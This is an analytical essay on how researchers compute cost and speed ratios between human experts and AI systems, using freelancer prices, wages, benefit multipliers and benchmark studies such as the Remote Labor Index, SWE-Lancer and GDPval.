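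Spending limits affect scores, as time limits do. Mercor (2026) varied the amount that models could spend on each APEX-Accounting task. Claude Fable 5 scored about 13% with a limit of $1 and 56% with a limit of $50, overtaking the cheaper Muse Spark 1.1 at a limit between $10 and $50. At the highest limit, Claude Fable 5 spent about $32 per run, while Muse Spark 1.1 spent about $5 and scored less than 4 percentage points lower. A cost ratio for accounting could therefore differ by a factor of about six depending on which of these two similarly accurate models a researcher chose.

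Researchers need to set these budgets themselves rather than compare long attempts with short ones. Benchek and colleagues found that models scored higher when given a larger budget, but under any one budget they scored lower on the tasks where they spent more. Models spend more when a task is hard, so the longer attempts look worse even though extra spending helps. The same is probably true of people, so someone who looked only at the accountants' working times and scores could mistakenly conclude that working longer makes accountants less accurate.

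### Experts who no longer want to work without AI

All these methods need people willing to do the task unaided, and in software such people have become hard to find. METR followed its 2025 trial with a second round that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The design was the same, but pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour.

METR (2026) reported in its February update that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding issues that AI could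 finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 9 hours each and the other four take 2 hours each. AI reduces the total by 38%, from 100 hours to 62. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the study finds a reduction of only 10%.

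The same selection can bias an ordinary human baseline. The tasks people refuse to do by hand are often the ones that take longest that way, and leaving them out makes the average human time too short and the speed ratio too low. People may also leave tasks unfinished after they are assigned. One developer in METR's study completed none of the tasks for which AI was prohibited. Some developers also wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they could use AI, so the quality of the work was not always equal.

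METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It is also considering giving everyone a fixed set of tasks. This would stop developers from holding back the tasks they dread, but it would also remove the familiarity that made the original study realistic. Another option is to have each person use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but those who dislike working without AI would have an even stronger reason not to take part.

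Other researchers let their baseliners use AI. In *AppSci-Bench*, two people attempted each of the seven tasks, and they could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with an agent that also ran on Opus 4.8. They present the human attempts as a response to the lack of non-AI baselines, but because both sides had the same model, the comparison mainly tests what a person adds to the model.

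Whether the agent outscored the humans depends on which person it is compared with. Averaged over the seven tasks, the agent scored 54%, compared with 49% for the lower-scoring person on each task and 66% for the higher-scoring one. Only two people did each task, so a study that recruited just one of them could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one. The agent's score also somewhat overstates its performance, because it averages three successful builds and leaves out any that failed.

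People had a clear advantage in finding out what each task required. Each task began with a vague request from a simulated client, who gave details only when asked. The human participants uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model. This is more useful than an unaided baseline to an employer who already uses AI and wants to know whether to keep the person involved.

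An assisted baseline is much less useful than an unaided one for measuring AI progress. In the invented task, a professional with an AI assistant takes 90 minutes and the AI system alone takes 5, a ratio of 18. If a new model halves both times, the ratio stays at 18 even though the AI system is twice as fast. An unaided person would still need 6 hours, so the ratio against that baseline would rise from 72 to 144. Studies with assisted baseliners should therefore name the tool and model that people used, since the human time will be out of date as soon as a better tool or model appears.

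## Prices paid to freelancers

A researcher who knows what a client paid a freelancer can calculate a cost ratio without knowing how long the work took. If the client paid $450 for a job and an AI system does it for $1, the ratio is 450, whether the freelancer worked for three hours or thirty. The client also decided who was expert enough to hire and whether the result was worth paying for, so the researcher doesn't have to. But the researcher still has to choose which price to use and find out what it covers.

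### Budgets, quotes and payouts

A budget is what a client offers before hiring anyone, a quote is what a freelancer asks for, and a payout is the amount finally paid. All three can differ for the same job.

Open Collective, a platform that community groups use to manage money, offers outside programmers bounties of $100 to $1,000 for resolving issues in its software, depending on each issue's importance and complexity. More complex issues probably take more hours, but more important ones don't necessarily, so a quick fix to a broken payment page could carry a larger bounty than a week of tidying up old code.

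Quotes vary because each bidder makes a separate guess. On the marketplace Freelancer, 71 people bid an average of $49 to fix a bug in a website's payment system, and one of them bid $100. Using that bid instead of the average would double the ratio of human cost to AI cost. Most of these quotes will never be paid, and even the winning one may change, because people bid before seeing the code. One bidder asked for the source code, server access and error logs before starting.

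A payout is closest to what the work cost, but the client may pay more than the freelancer receives. Under Comunica's *Bounty Procedures*, which cover paid work on an open-source data tool, an association keeps 15% of what a company pays. If the company pays $1,000, the developer gets $850, so a cost ratio based on the payment is 18% higher than one based on the developer's earnings.

A fixed price also has to cover more than the expected hours. Suppose a freelancer quotes for the invented task, which takes 6 hours at $50 an hour. The freelancer sees a 20% chance that the client will demand changes taking 5 more hours, and wants a margin for unpaid time spent bidding on other jobs. The platform also keeps 10% of the price.

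| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| 6 expected hours at $50 | $240 + $60 = $300 |
| Rework: 20% × 5 hours × $50 | $50 |
| Margin | $55 |
| Platform fee: 10% of the price | $45 |
| **Client pays** | **$450** |

Against an AI system that costs $1, the cost ratio is 450 instead of the earlier 300. That is fair if the client would otherwise have paid $450. But a researcher who estimates the hours by dividing $450 by the $50 hourly rate gets 9 instead of 6, which raises the speed ratio from 72 to 108 even though the work took no longer.

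### Prices in the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected prices and hours for 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and web games. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought examples of their past work. Each example included a brief, any input files and the finished product, which later served as the standard for judging AI work. They paid $15 to $200 per example, or $41 on average, but this fee is separate from the project prices in the benchmark. They collected 550 projects this way, discarded many, and added a few from other sources, including digital work found online.

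For most projects, the professional who did the work reported the hours and the price. If someone gave a range, the researchers took the midpoint.

| | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 28.9 | 11.5 | 450 |
| Price | $633 | $200 | $22,500 |

The price is either what the freelancer earned or what the professional considered a fair price for recreating the work from scratch. The earnings may or may not include platform fees, and the fair-price estimates didn't need a client's agreement. The published averages combine both kinds of price.

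Dividing the mean price by the mean hours gives about $22 an hour, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of projects, because prices are available for 95% of projects and hours for 84%. The recruited freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. This comparison is rough, since a few busy, low-paid freelancers could pull the $10 figure down. But the $22 figure could also be too high, because the freelancers may have sold the researchers their best-paid work, forgotten some of the hours, or given fair prices that were higher than clients usually pay. At $10 an hour, the average project would cost $289, and a cost ratio based on it would be less than half as large. Adjusting for inflation would have the opposite effect, because many of the prices are several years old and the researchers didn't adjust them.

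Mazeika and colleagues use the prices in two measures. "Dollars earned" is the total that freelancers charged for the projects that an agent completes at least as well as the professional did. "Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set if each project is done by the cheapest method that works. Suppose freelancers charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an agent can complete only the first, for $2. Dollars earned is $100, and autoflation is 1 − (2 + 200 + 700) / 1,000 = 9.8%.

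The prices in the benchmark add up to $143,991. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. (In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a completion rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.) As with GDPval's dollar values, a few large projects strongly affect the results. The most expensive one makes up about 16% of the total, so an agent that completed only that project would earn 13 times as much as Manus did.

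"Earned" is used loosely here, since nobody paid the agents. The measure is better read as the amount that clients had been paying people for such work, because if an agent could reliably do a $200 job for $2, competition would soon push the price well below $200.

A simple cost ratio based on these prices would have been badly misleading at launch. The mean project price was 270 times the average cost of an AI attempt, $2.34, but nearly all the attempts failed. At that average, attempting all 240 projects would cost about $560. Manus's successes were worth $1,720, about 3 times as much. Someone would also have to check the attempts to find the successes. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes per judgement on average, or 46 hours for the whole set. At $22 an hour, checking would add about $1,000 and lower the ratio to 1.1.

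### SWE-Lancer and price as a stand-in for time

Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs from Upwork, in February 2025. Its roughly 1,400 payouts average about $700.

Expensify, the software company whose jobs make up the benchmark, requires a lot of work from its freelancers besides writing code. According to its contributor guide, a programmer must first reproduce the bug and write a proposal that explains its cause and a solution. Only the programmer with the winning proposal gets the job. They then test the change on several kinds of device, answer reviewers and post daily updates. Expensify pays them at least seven days after it releases the change, and later if the change breaks something else.

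A freelancer's payout has to make up for rejected proposals, review and delayed payment. If each proposal takes an hour and one in five wins, a freelancer spends an average of four hours on unsuccessful proposals for every paid job. Those hours add to the cost of hiring freelancers, but they don't make a bug harder for an AI model to fix.

Prices also rose on issues that stayed unsolved. Suppose a company offers $250 for a fix, gets no good proposals, and raises the offer until someone solves the issue for $1,000. If the bug was harder than it looked, the payout is a better guide to the hours than the first offer was. But a two-hour fix could also cost $1,000 if the first offer was too low or the few people who knew that part of the code were busy.

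This bears on a result that puzzled METR. SWE-Lancer's payouts don't correlate with how often models succeed, even though payouts should roughly track engineers' hours and human time usually predicts success. In the office benchmark described earlier, for example, Zhou and colleagues found that both people and models scored lower on tasks that took people longer.

Ordinary noise in the prices probably can't explain the missing correlation between price and model success in SWE-Lancer. In the Remote Labor Index, the correlation between the logarithms of price and hours is 0.785. If the correlation between hours and model success on some set of tasks is −0.5, and price is related to success only through hours, the correlation between price and success should be 0.785 × −0.5, or about −0.39, which would be easy to detect in 1,400 tasks. So either SWE-Lancer's payouts track hours much less closely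 than the Remote Labor Index's prices do, or hours matter unusually little for success on SWE-Lancer's jobs. The Remote Labor Index may also overstate how closely prices track hours, because the same person reported both numbers, and someone who had forgotten the hours could have worked them out from the price.

Separate evidence suggests that difficulty raises pay even when it doesn't add hours. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) studied workers on a platform for small expert tasks, in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after accounting for field, credentials and experience. Much of the gap remained after also accounting for completion time. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of people with the right judgement. If so, dividing a hard task's price by a standard hourly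 rate overstates how long the task takes.

Estimated prices add another source of error. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes a benchmark, inspired by SWE-Lancer, of over 1,100 programming tasks with an average estimated price of about $306 and a total value of roughly $1.6 million. But 1,100 tasks at $306 would total about $340,000, so these figures can't all describe the same set of tasks. If the prices were real payouts, someone could at least check the total against payment records.

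### Verified payouts, recalled prices and study fees

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 completed jobs from Upwork's marketplace, each with a verified client payment. The researchers chose simple, well-defined jobs with a fixed price and a single payment stage, and left out hourly contracts because their scope is less clear. Experts who hadn't seen the original work used the client's post to write 5 to 20 criteria for each job.

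When an AI agent meets all the critical and important criteria, Yi and colleagues add the job's payout to the "economic value captured". This may give the agent too much credit. The client paid for work they accepted, which may have included polish, messages and several rounds of changes, while the criteria cover only what an expert can check quickly. The researchers acknowledge that meeting the criteria is not the same as client acceptance.

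UpBench's data include the start and end of each contract, which show elapsed time rather than time spent working. The contract for a three-hour translation can stay open for a week if the client is on holiday. The data are therefore much better for estimating cost ratios than speed ratios.

The paper also compares ways of doing a job by their expected net value, sV − c, where s is the chance of success, V is the value of success and c is the cost. A payout is the cost of the human work and usually only a lower limit on its value to the client, so it would be a mistake to use it for both V and c. A person who always succeeds would then have a net value of zero, and no client would have a reason to hire anyone.

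Zhou and colleagues wanted a market price for every task in OmegaUse-OfficeVal. For about 20% of the tasks, the office workers who proposed them recalled what similar jobs had cost when outsourced online. For the rest, three experts each estimated a price from the occupation, the task's complexity and typical pay. Because the experts' estimates are partly based on wages, they aren't independent evidence of what clients pay.

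The researchers averaged the three estimates unless one was an outlier. They dropped the highest estimate if the gap between it and the middle one was at least twice the gap between the middle and lowest, and they treated the lowest in the same way. For example, estimates of $4, $5 and $9 give a price of $4.50 instead of $6. The rule probably lowers the average, because guesses about prices tend to have more extreme values at the top than at the bottom.

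Wang and colleagues compared the costs of freelancers and AI agents doing the same tasks, using what the freelancers charged to take part in the study. They hired three people from Upwork for each of 16 tasks, and the average charge was $24.79 per task. The open-source agent OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or about 1/26 and 1/10 of the average freelancer charge.

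The paper doesn't explain how the researchers and freelancers agreed on these charges, or whether the charges include Upwork's fees. The freelancers had to let the researchers record their clicks, keystrokes and screens, and some may have wanted extra money for that. They could use AI tools, and about a quarter of their recorded workflows involved at least one, so the charges are not prices for unaided work.

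The freelancers also had a higher average success rate, 84.6%, compared with 34.5% for the agent with GPT-4o and 50.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. Dividing each cost by the corresponding success rate lowers the ratio of freelancer cost to agent cost from 26 to 11 for GPT-4o and from 10 to 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why the same work has different prices

Prices depend heavily on where people live. OmegaUse's average price, converted from Chinese yuan, is $6.86 for 2.32 hours of work, or about $3 an hour. At the $22 an hour implied by the Remote Labor Index, the average OmegaUse task would cost about $51. The table compares cost ratios at these two prices.

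| Model | AI cost per task | Cost ratio at $6.86 | Cost ratio at $51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.48 | 4.6 | 34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | $0.22 | 32 | 238 |
| MiniMax M3 | $1.76 | 3.9 | 29 |

Both columns cover the same work and the same models. The lower ratios apply to a Chinese company that would hire a junior worker locally, and the higher ones are closer to what a client on an international marketplace would see.

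The overall level of prices matters less when researchers use them only to weight tasks. GLM-5.2 had the best average score in OmegaUse, but Qwen3.7-Plus scored 14% higher than GLM-5.2 when each task counted in proportion to its price. Multiplying every price by seven would not change that lead.

Freelancers' prices also depend on their bargaining power. Freelancers Union (2026), an advocacy group, cites an Upwork report in which the share of skilled workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year, and argues that clients use the platforms to find good people as cheaply as possible. If more freelancers compete for the same jobs, prices fall even though nobody works faster. Competition from cheap AI tools could also lower prices. If it cut the price of a logo from $200 to $100, the human-to-AI cost ratio for logos would halve.

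Reputation and urgency can also change the price of the same hours. A newcomer may accept very little for a first good review, while someone with a long record can charge more. A client who needs the work by tomorrow may have to pay extra, so a price is hard to interpret without the delivery time. *Tendem*, a paper on a service that combines AI with human workers, therefore treats quality, time and price as separate concerns for clients when comparing the service with marketplace freelancers.

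Even a complete record of freelance prices would cover only some kinds of work. People post jobs online when a stranger can do them from a written brief, which excludes much of what employees do. Benchmarks exclude even more. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, most legal work, and content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. They found that their average project took about as long as the average among 275 jobs done by a random sample of Upwork freelancers. This suggests that the projects are typical of Upwork in length, but it doesn't show that their prices are a good estimate of the cost of salaried work.

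The benchmarks also leave out failed jobs. The Remote Labor Index keeps only projects with an acceptable human result, and UpBench keeps only completed jobs. Suppose each job is priced at $200, but one in five produces nothing usable and the client still pays half the price for it. Five jobs then cost $900 and yield four good results, or $225 each. A cost ratio that counts only successful jobs would understate the human cost by 11%.

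### What a buyer saves

One argument for using prices instead of hours is that prices show what a client saves. A company that used to pay $450 for a job and now pays $1 for an equally good result saves $449, regardless of the freelancer's hours, country or bargaining position. An invoice also records what someone paid, while multiplying hours by a wage only estimates what the work should cost.

This is a good argument for using payouts to measure a client's savings. It is much weaker for budgets, quotes and "fair prices", which clients may never have paid. It also assumes that the client would have bought the work again at the same price. If a company would have paid a freelancer for only one logo, but has an AI system make 50 because they are nearly free, it has saved the price of one logo.

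Hiring a freelancer also takes effort from the client that the invoice doesn't include. Muralidhar, Rintel and Suri (2022) studied freelancers and clients on a platform for larger jobs and found that both sides put work into finding a match and collaborating, and tried to reduce that work by working with the same people again. An AI system may remove some of that effort, but the client still has to explain the job and check the result.

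The difference in cost is also more useful to a client than the ratio. If a freelancer charges $450 and the AI system costs $2 instead of $1, the ratio halves from 450 to 225, but the saving falls only from $449 to $448. Adding a $50 hour of checking to the original $1 cost would cut the ratio from 450 to about 9 but reduce the saving by only about 11%.

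## Turning expert hours into money

A freelance price already combines hours and pay, but most studies start from hours and need an hourly rate to convert them into money. The available rates for one profession can differ far more than plausible estimates of the hours. The table shows the cost of seven hours of a US lawyer's work, roughly the length of an average GDPval task, at different rates.

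| Hourly price | Per hour | Seven hours | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage | $72.67 | $509 | Employer, as pay |
| Median wage plus benefits | $105 | $735 | Employer, as pay and benefits |
| 90th-percentile wage | $115 or more | $805 or more | Employer of a top earner |
| Median wage plus benefits and overhead | $160 (assumed) | $1,120 | Employer, in total |
| Average US billing rate | $362 | $2,534 | Client |
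| Average billing rate in Washington, DC | $498 | $3,486 | Client in Washington |
| Court rate for 35 or more years' experience | $998 | $6,986 | Side that owes the other's legal fees |

The bottom price is almost 14 times the top one, although the lawyer's working time is the same. If an AI system did the work for $2, the cost ratio could range from about 250 to 3,500.

The wages come from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 23-1011.00*, which uses government data for 2024. The billing rates are for 2026, so if lawyers' pay has risen since 2024, the table slightly exaggerates the gap between the two. The $160 includes an assumed $55 an hour for overhead such as office space, software and support staff, which official wage statistics don't cover.

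### What each price covers

The US government's wage figures for each occupation come from a large survey of employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the figures include base pay, commissions and production bonuses, but exclude overtime pay, other bonuses and the employer's cost of benefits. The survey also leaves out self-employed people and partners in unincorporated firms, so it probably misses many of the best-paid lawyers.

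For salaried workers, the hourly wage is the annual salary divided by 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours). The median lawyer's salary of $151,160 therefore converts to $72.67 an hour. A lawyer with the same salary who works 2,500 hours a year earns about $60 per hour worked.

The 90th-percentile wage is a better guide to what a top earner costs, but the published figure for lawyers is only a lower bound, "$115.00+", so researchers need another source to price a leading lawyer's time.

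Clio's *How Much Should I Charge as a Lawyer in District of Columbia?* (2026) gives a national average billing rate of $362, based on data from tens of thousands of legal professionals. Rates in Washington, D.C. range from $245 to $711 depending on the area of law.

A $73 hourly wage can lead to a $362 hourly bill. For example, suppose the firm's full cost is $160 per hour worked, and the lawyer can bill clients for only 60% of those hours. The firm then needs $267 per billed hour to break even, which leaves $95 for profit and unpaid invoices. This reconstruction is rough because the billing data include lawyers that the wage survey leaves out.

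The highest rate in the table comes from *The Fitzpatrick Matrix*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which lists fees for complex federal litigation by years of experience. Bloomberg Law's *Fitzpatrick Matrix Adopted for Setting DC Attorneys’ Fees Awards* (2023) reports that a federal judge called the matrix the correct way to establish market rates in Washington, in a case where a government employee received $526,101 in legal fees. The top rate rose by 7% between 2025 and 2026. Updating only this rate would raise the cost ratio by 7%, even if lawyers and AI systems worked as before.

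### Adding benefits to a wage

In June 2026, private employers in the US paid an average of $32.82 in wages and $14.07 in benefits per hour worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Benefits were 30% of total compensation but 43% of wages. These percentages are easy to confuse, and multiplying wages by 1.3 instead of 1.43 gives a labour cost about 9% too low.

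The right multiplier also depends on the job. More detailed Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for March imply a multiplier of 1.44 for professional occupations, 1.48 for management, business and financial occupations, and 1.30 for service jobs. The table uses 1.44 for lawyers. Part-time workers get fewer benefits, so their multiplier is about 1.25, compared with 1.46 for full-time workers.

These multipliers suit the government's occupational wages because they count paid leave, overtime premiums and year-end bonuses as benefits, and the occupational wages leave those out. Applying them to someone's total pay, including a year-end bonus, would count the bonus twice. The Bureau will drop workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, from its figures for December 2026 onwards. This will lower the average multiplier by about 0.01, even though employers' costs won't fall as a result.

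### The prices that studies chose

GDPval's median wages come to about $54 an hour across the 220 gold tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues required their experts to have at least four years of experience and a record of promotion and management responsibility, so the median probably understates what those experts cost, as they acknowledge.

Accountants' wages suggest how large the difference might be. In 2025 their median wage was $40.23 an hour, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 13-2011.00*. The 75th percentile was $52.80, 31% above the median, and the 90th was $69.27, 72% above the median. Adding benefits to the 90th-percentile wage gives about $103 an hour, more than two and a half times the median wage.

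Barton also used the US median wage for the accountants in Mercor's study. Adding benefits would raise the published cost ratio from 49 to about 73.

Some researchers prefer the mean. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval cost $566,296 to produce. It assumes five reviews of 109 minutes for each task and multiplies the time by the mean hourly wage in each occupation. For accountants, the mean is $45.56, 13% above the median, because a few high earners pull it up. The mean is better for estimating the total cost of many people's work, as long as those people are typical of their occupation. GDPval's reviewers were unusually experienced, so the actual cost may have been higher. The 109 minutes is also a rough guess for these reviews, because it is how long graders took to assess a model's finished work.

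*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) values AI output by multiplying an expert's recorded time by the median wage. It records expert time both without AI and with it. If the median wage is $50 an hour and an expert takes six hours alone and two hours with AI, the same AI output is worth $300 based on the unaided time and $100 based on the aided time. The paper uses the unaided time as its main reference because that value doesn't depend on which AI model helped the expert.

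For AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues looked up wages for each professional role a task would require, took the 25th and 75th percentiles as low and high values, and multiplied both by 1.3 for benefits in the US. At these rates, the benchmark's 2,420 expert-corrected hours were worth $154,000 to $231,000, or about $64 to $95 an hour.

This range reflects differences in pay but not uncertainty about the hours. With the model's original estimate of 3,240 hours, the value would have been $217,000 to $326,000, almost entirely above the published range.

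The multiplier of 1.3 is probably too low for these jobs. Lu and colleagues describe it as covering healthcare, retirement and paid time off. It is about right for those items, since insurance, retirement and paid leave add 29% to wages in the March figures for professional occupations. But bonuses, payroll taxes and other required contributions add another 15%. A multiplier of 1.44 would include these too, and would raise the benchmark's value to roughly $171,000 to $257,000. The highest multiplier in the researchers' sensitivity analysis, which started at 1.2, was 1.4.

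The procurement tasks show why researchers should correct hours and pay separately. An expert gave an hourly rate of 213 yuan for these tasks, and the paper takes this to imply a 67% cut in the hours. The remaining 236 hours have a US value of $86 to $130 each, compared with $65 to $97 for software engineering. It is hard to believe that procurement work is worth more per hour, because the median hourly wage is about $37 for buyers and purchasing agents and $65 for software developers. Either the corrected hours are too low or the dollar value is too high.

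### The choice of country

Lu and colleagues also priced the same hours at Beijing wages, multiplied by 1.45 to cover compulsory social insurance contributions and annual bonuses. This gave 391,000 to 570,000 yuan. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is $56,000 to $81,000, a little over a third of the US value.

No single conversion factor works for every job. At the same exchange rate, the US value is about 2.1 times the Chinese value for the finance tasks and about 3.6 times for software engineering. Dividing all US values by the overall factor of 2.8 would therefore understate the cost of Chinese financial work and overstate the cost of Chinese software work.

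The right country for pricing the work is usually the one where people would otherwise do it. Many of AlphaEval's tasks come from companies in China, so the Chinese value is probably closer to what those companies would spend. For a US company that would otherwise send the work abroad, the relevant baseline is the foreign price.

Using the same hours for both countries also assumes that the work takes equally long in each. People in different countries may use different software, follow different rules or produce more or less detailed reports. Ideally, the hours and the wages would come from the same country.

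### Whose hours and whose wage

The hours and the wage should also describe the same kind of person. Suppose three accountants can do a task equally well. The times below are invented, and the hourly wages are the 25th percentile, median and 90th percentile from O*NET OnLine. The AI system costs $2.

| Hours | Wage | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior's 10 hours | Junior's $32.22 | $322 | 161 |
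| Typical accountant's 7 hours | Median $40.23 | $282 | 141 |
| Senior's 4 hours | Senior's $69.27 | $277 | 139 |
| Senior's 4 hours | Median $40.23 | $161 | 80 |
| Junior's 10 hours | Senior's $69.27 | $693 | 346 |

When each person's hours are priced at their own wage, the three ratios are close, because the faster people earn more. Pricing the senior's four hours at the median wage understates the human cost by 42%. Pricing the junior's ten hours at the senior's wage more than doubles the junior's cost.

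A median wage can therefore be appropriate for work by experienced people. It is the right price for GDPval's hours if the experts reported how long the task takes a typical colleague, but it is probably too low if they reported how long they would need themselves. The experts gave the "real-world time required", which could mean either.

A faster expert can cost less per task even at a higher hourly rate, especially when the speed comes from knowing the project. In METR's experiment with its own code, one issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At the US median wage for software developers, the maintainer's time costs about $5 and the contractor's about $88. The maintainer's hourly rate would have to be 16 times the contractor's for the two costs to be equal.

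Billing rates have the same problem, because law firms give some work to cheaper staff. Clio puts the average US billing rate for non-lawyers at $194 an hour. If a lawyer does four of the seven hours and a paralegal does three, the client pays $2,030 instead of $2,534. A study that times a lawyer doing everything would overstate the bill by about 25%.

Researchers can avoid most of these mistakes by asking baseliners what they normally earn and pricing each person's hours at that rate. If people don't want to say, their years of experience and job title would at least narrow the range of likely rates.

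### Matching the AI side

AI work can also have several prices. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each task three times and used the average amount invoiced for the model, which is what one more task costs a customer whose system is already running. A company that wants to rely on the output also has to pay for setup, maintenance and people to check the results.

A fair cost ratio includes the same kinds of cost on both sides. A marginal-cost comparison counts only what one more task adds, such as an extra hour of work or an extra model call. A full-cost comparison also includes the person's overhead and the AI system's setup and maintenance. A market-price comparison uses what a client pays for the person's work and for the AI's.

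Suppose the AI system spends $2 drafting a document that would take the lawyer seven hours, and the lawyer then spends an hour checking it. Setup and maintenance cost $30,000 for 1,000 documents, or $30 each. If the firm sells the document to a client, it bills for the hour of checking and adds a $100 technology fee.

| Comparison | Human cost | AI cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost with marginal cost | $509 | $2 + $73 = $75 | 6.8 |
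| Full cost with full cost | $1,120 | $2 + $160 + $30 = $192 | 5.8 |
| Market price with market price | $2,534 | $362 + $100 = $462 | 5.5 |
| Billing rate with the model's bill alone | $2,534 | $2 | 1,267 |
| Wage with full AI cost | $509 | $192 | 2.7 |

The three consistent comparisons give similar ratios because most of the AI cost is now the hour a lawyer spends checking the draft, and the price of that hour rises along with the price of the other seven hours. If nobody had to check the draft, the ratios would be 254, 35 and 25, so the choice of price would matter much more, even in consistent comparisons.

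Comparing an expert's billing rate with only the cost of running the model makes AI look far too cheap. The $2,534 charged to the client includes the firm's overhead and profit, while the $2 model bill includes neither. Some of these costs remain when an AI system does the drafting, because the firm still has to find clients and take responsibility for mistakes. *Parthenon Law* uses this kind of comparison to get its ratio of about 5,400. If the client also paid for a lawyer to spend one hour checking the work, at the paper's rate of $349, the ratio would fall to 13.

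The opposite mistake makes AI look too expensive. A company might charge an AI project for licences, consultants and security reviews, but count only wages for the employees who do the work now, leaving out their office space and IT support. This mistake is probably more common in company budgets than in research papers, since an AI project tends to have its own budget while employees' overhead is spread over several others.

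A full-cost ratio also depends on how much work the system does. If the firm produces only 100 documents, the same $30,000 setup cost adds $300 to each, and the ratio falls from 5.8 to 2.4. With 10,000 documents, it rises to 6.8. A company that reports a full-cost ratio should say how many tasks it spread the setup cost over.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, points out that a cheaper run can increase total spending if it leads to more rework. For example, if a new model cuts the cost of a draft from $2 to $0.50 but adds ten minutes of checking, the firm saves $1.50 and spends about $27 more on the lawyer's time. *Work Agents* (2026), another survey, cites a finding that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human assessment before a company can rely on them. So two agents with the same price and benchmark score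 may differ in full cost.

Researchers can report recorded working time and estimated market price separately instead of settling on one price, as Zhou and colleagues did in OmegaUse-OfficeVal. A reader can then multiply the hours by a local wage to estimate an employer's cost, or use the market price to estimate what a client would pay.

### Whether a saved hour saves money

A salaried lawyer earns the same whether a document takes seven hours or one. The employer saves cash only if it then employs fewer people or buys less outside help, which may take a long time or never happen.

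Small savings spread over many people are especially hard to turn into cash. If ten lawyers each save four hours a week, the firm has freed 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time job. But if one specialises in tax and another in divorce, they can't easily take over each other's work, and the firm may still need all ten. The firm could much more easily save a salary if one lawyer spent the whole week on documents that AI can draft.

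An hour saved can be worth more or less to the firm than the lawyer's wage of $73. If the firm has been turning clients away, the lawyer can use the hour for work that brings in up to $362. If the firm has no other work for the lawyer, the hour is worth nothing to it in the short run. A study that values the hour at the wage implicitly assumes that the lawyer will spend it on other work worth about that much.

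Who benefits depends on the contract, though the cost of producing the document falls by the same amount either way. A firm that bills by the hour and needs one hour instead of seven loses $2,172 in revenue, unless it can fill the other six with paid work or charge more for the document. The client gets most of the saving. If the firm had agreed a fixed price of $2,534, it would keep the full amount and have six hours left over.

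For these reasons, *Work Agents* warns against treating human working hours as the actual economic return from AI. It distinguishes between the cost of running an agent, the potential value of the work, and the return after a company has paid for human oversight. Hours multiplied by a wage are at best an estimate of the potential value.

Savings are easier to realise over a longer period. A company that can't cut anyone's salary this month may not need to replace the next person who leaves, and after a few years it may be able to rent a smaller office. Marginal cost is therefore a better guide for deciding whether to use AI for one more task this week, and full cost for deciding how many people to employ in five years.

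## Work that the clock leaves out

Researchers usually time and price only the middle of a job, when someone already knows what to produce and is producing it. Suppose a sales director asks an analyst for a report on falling sales in one region. Before starting, the analyst has to find out what the director wants to decide, get access to the data and learn which figures colleagues distrust. Halfway through, the analyst asks the finance team about an odd number and attends a meeting where the plan changes. Afterwards, the director reads the report and asks for revisions, and the analyst hands the final version to the regional team.

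Coordination overhead is the time spent on briefing, questions, meetings, handovers and revisions around a task. Most comparisons of human and AI work leave out at least some of it.

### What the published hours include

| Part of the job | GDPval | METR's longer tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the client wants | Unclear | Only reading the instructions | Unclear |
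| Gathering material and context | Unclear | Only looking things up | Unclear |
| Producing the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions and meetings | Unclear | None take place | Unclear |
| Checking one's own work | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Review by someone else | No | No | No |
| Revisions after review | Unclear | None take place | Probably |

METR's times are the easiest to interpret. People and AI agents each work alone from the same instructions, so the human times include almost no coordination overhead.

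GDPval's task times are harder to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication between people, but experts who report how long a task takes in their real work may well include time spent on phone calls.

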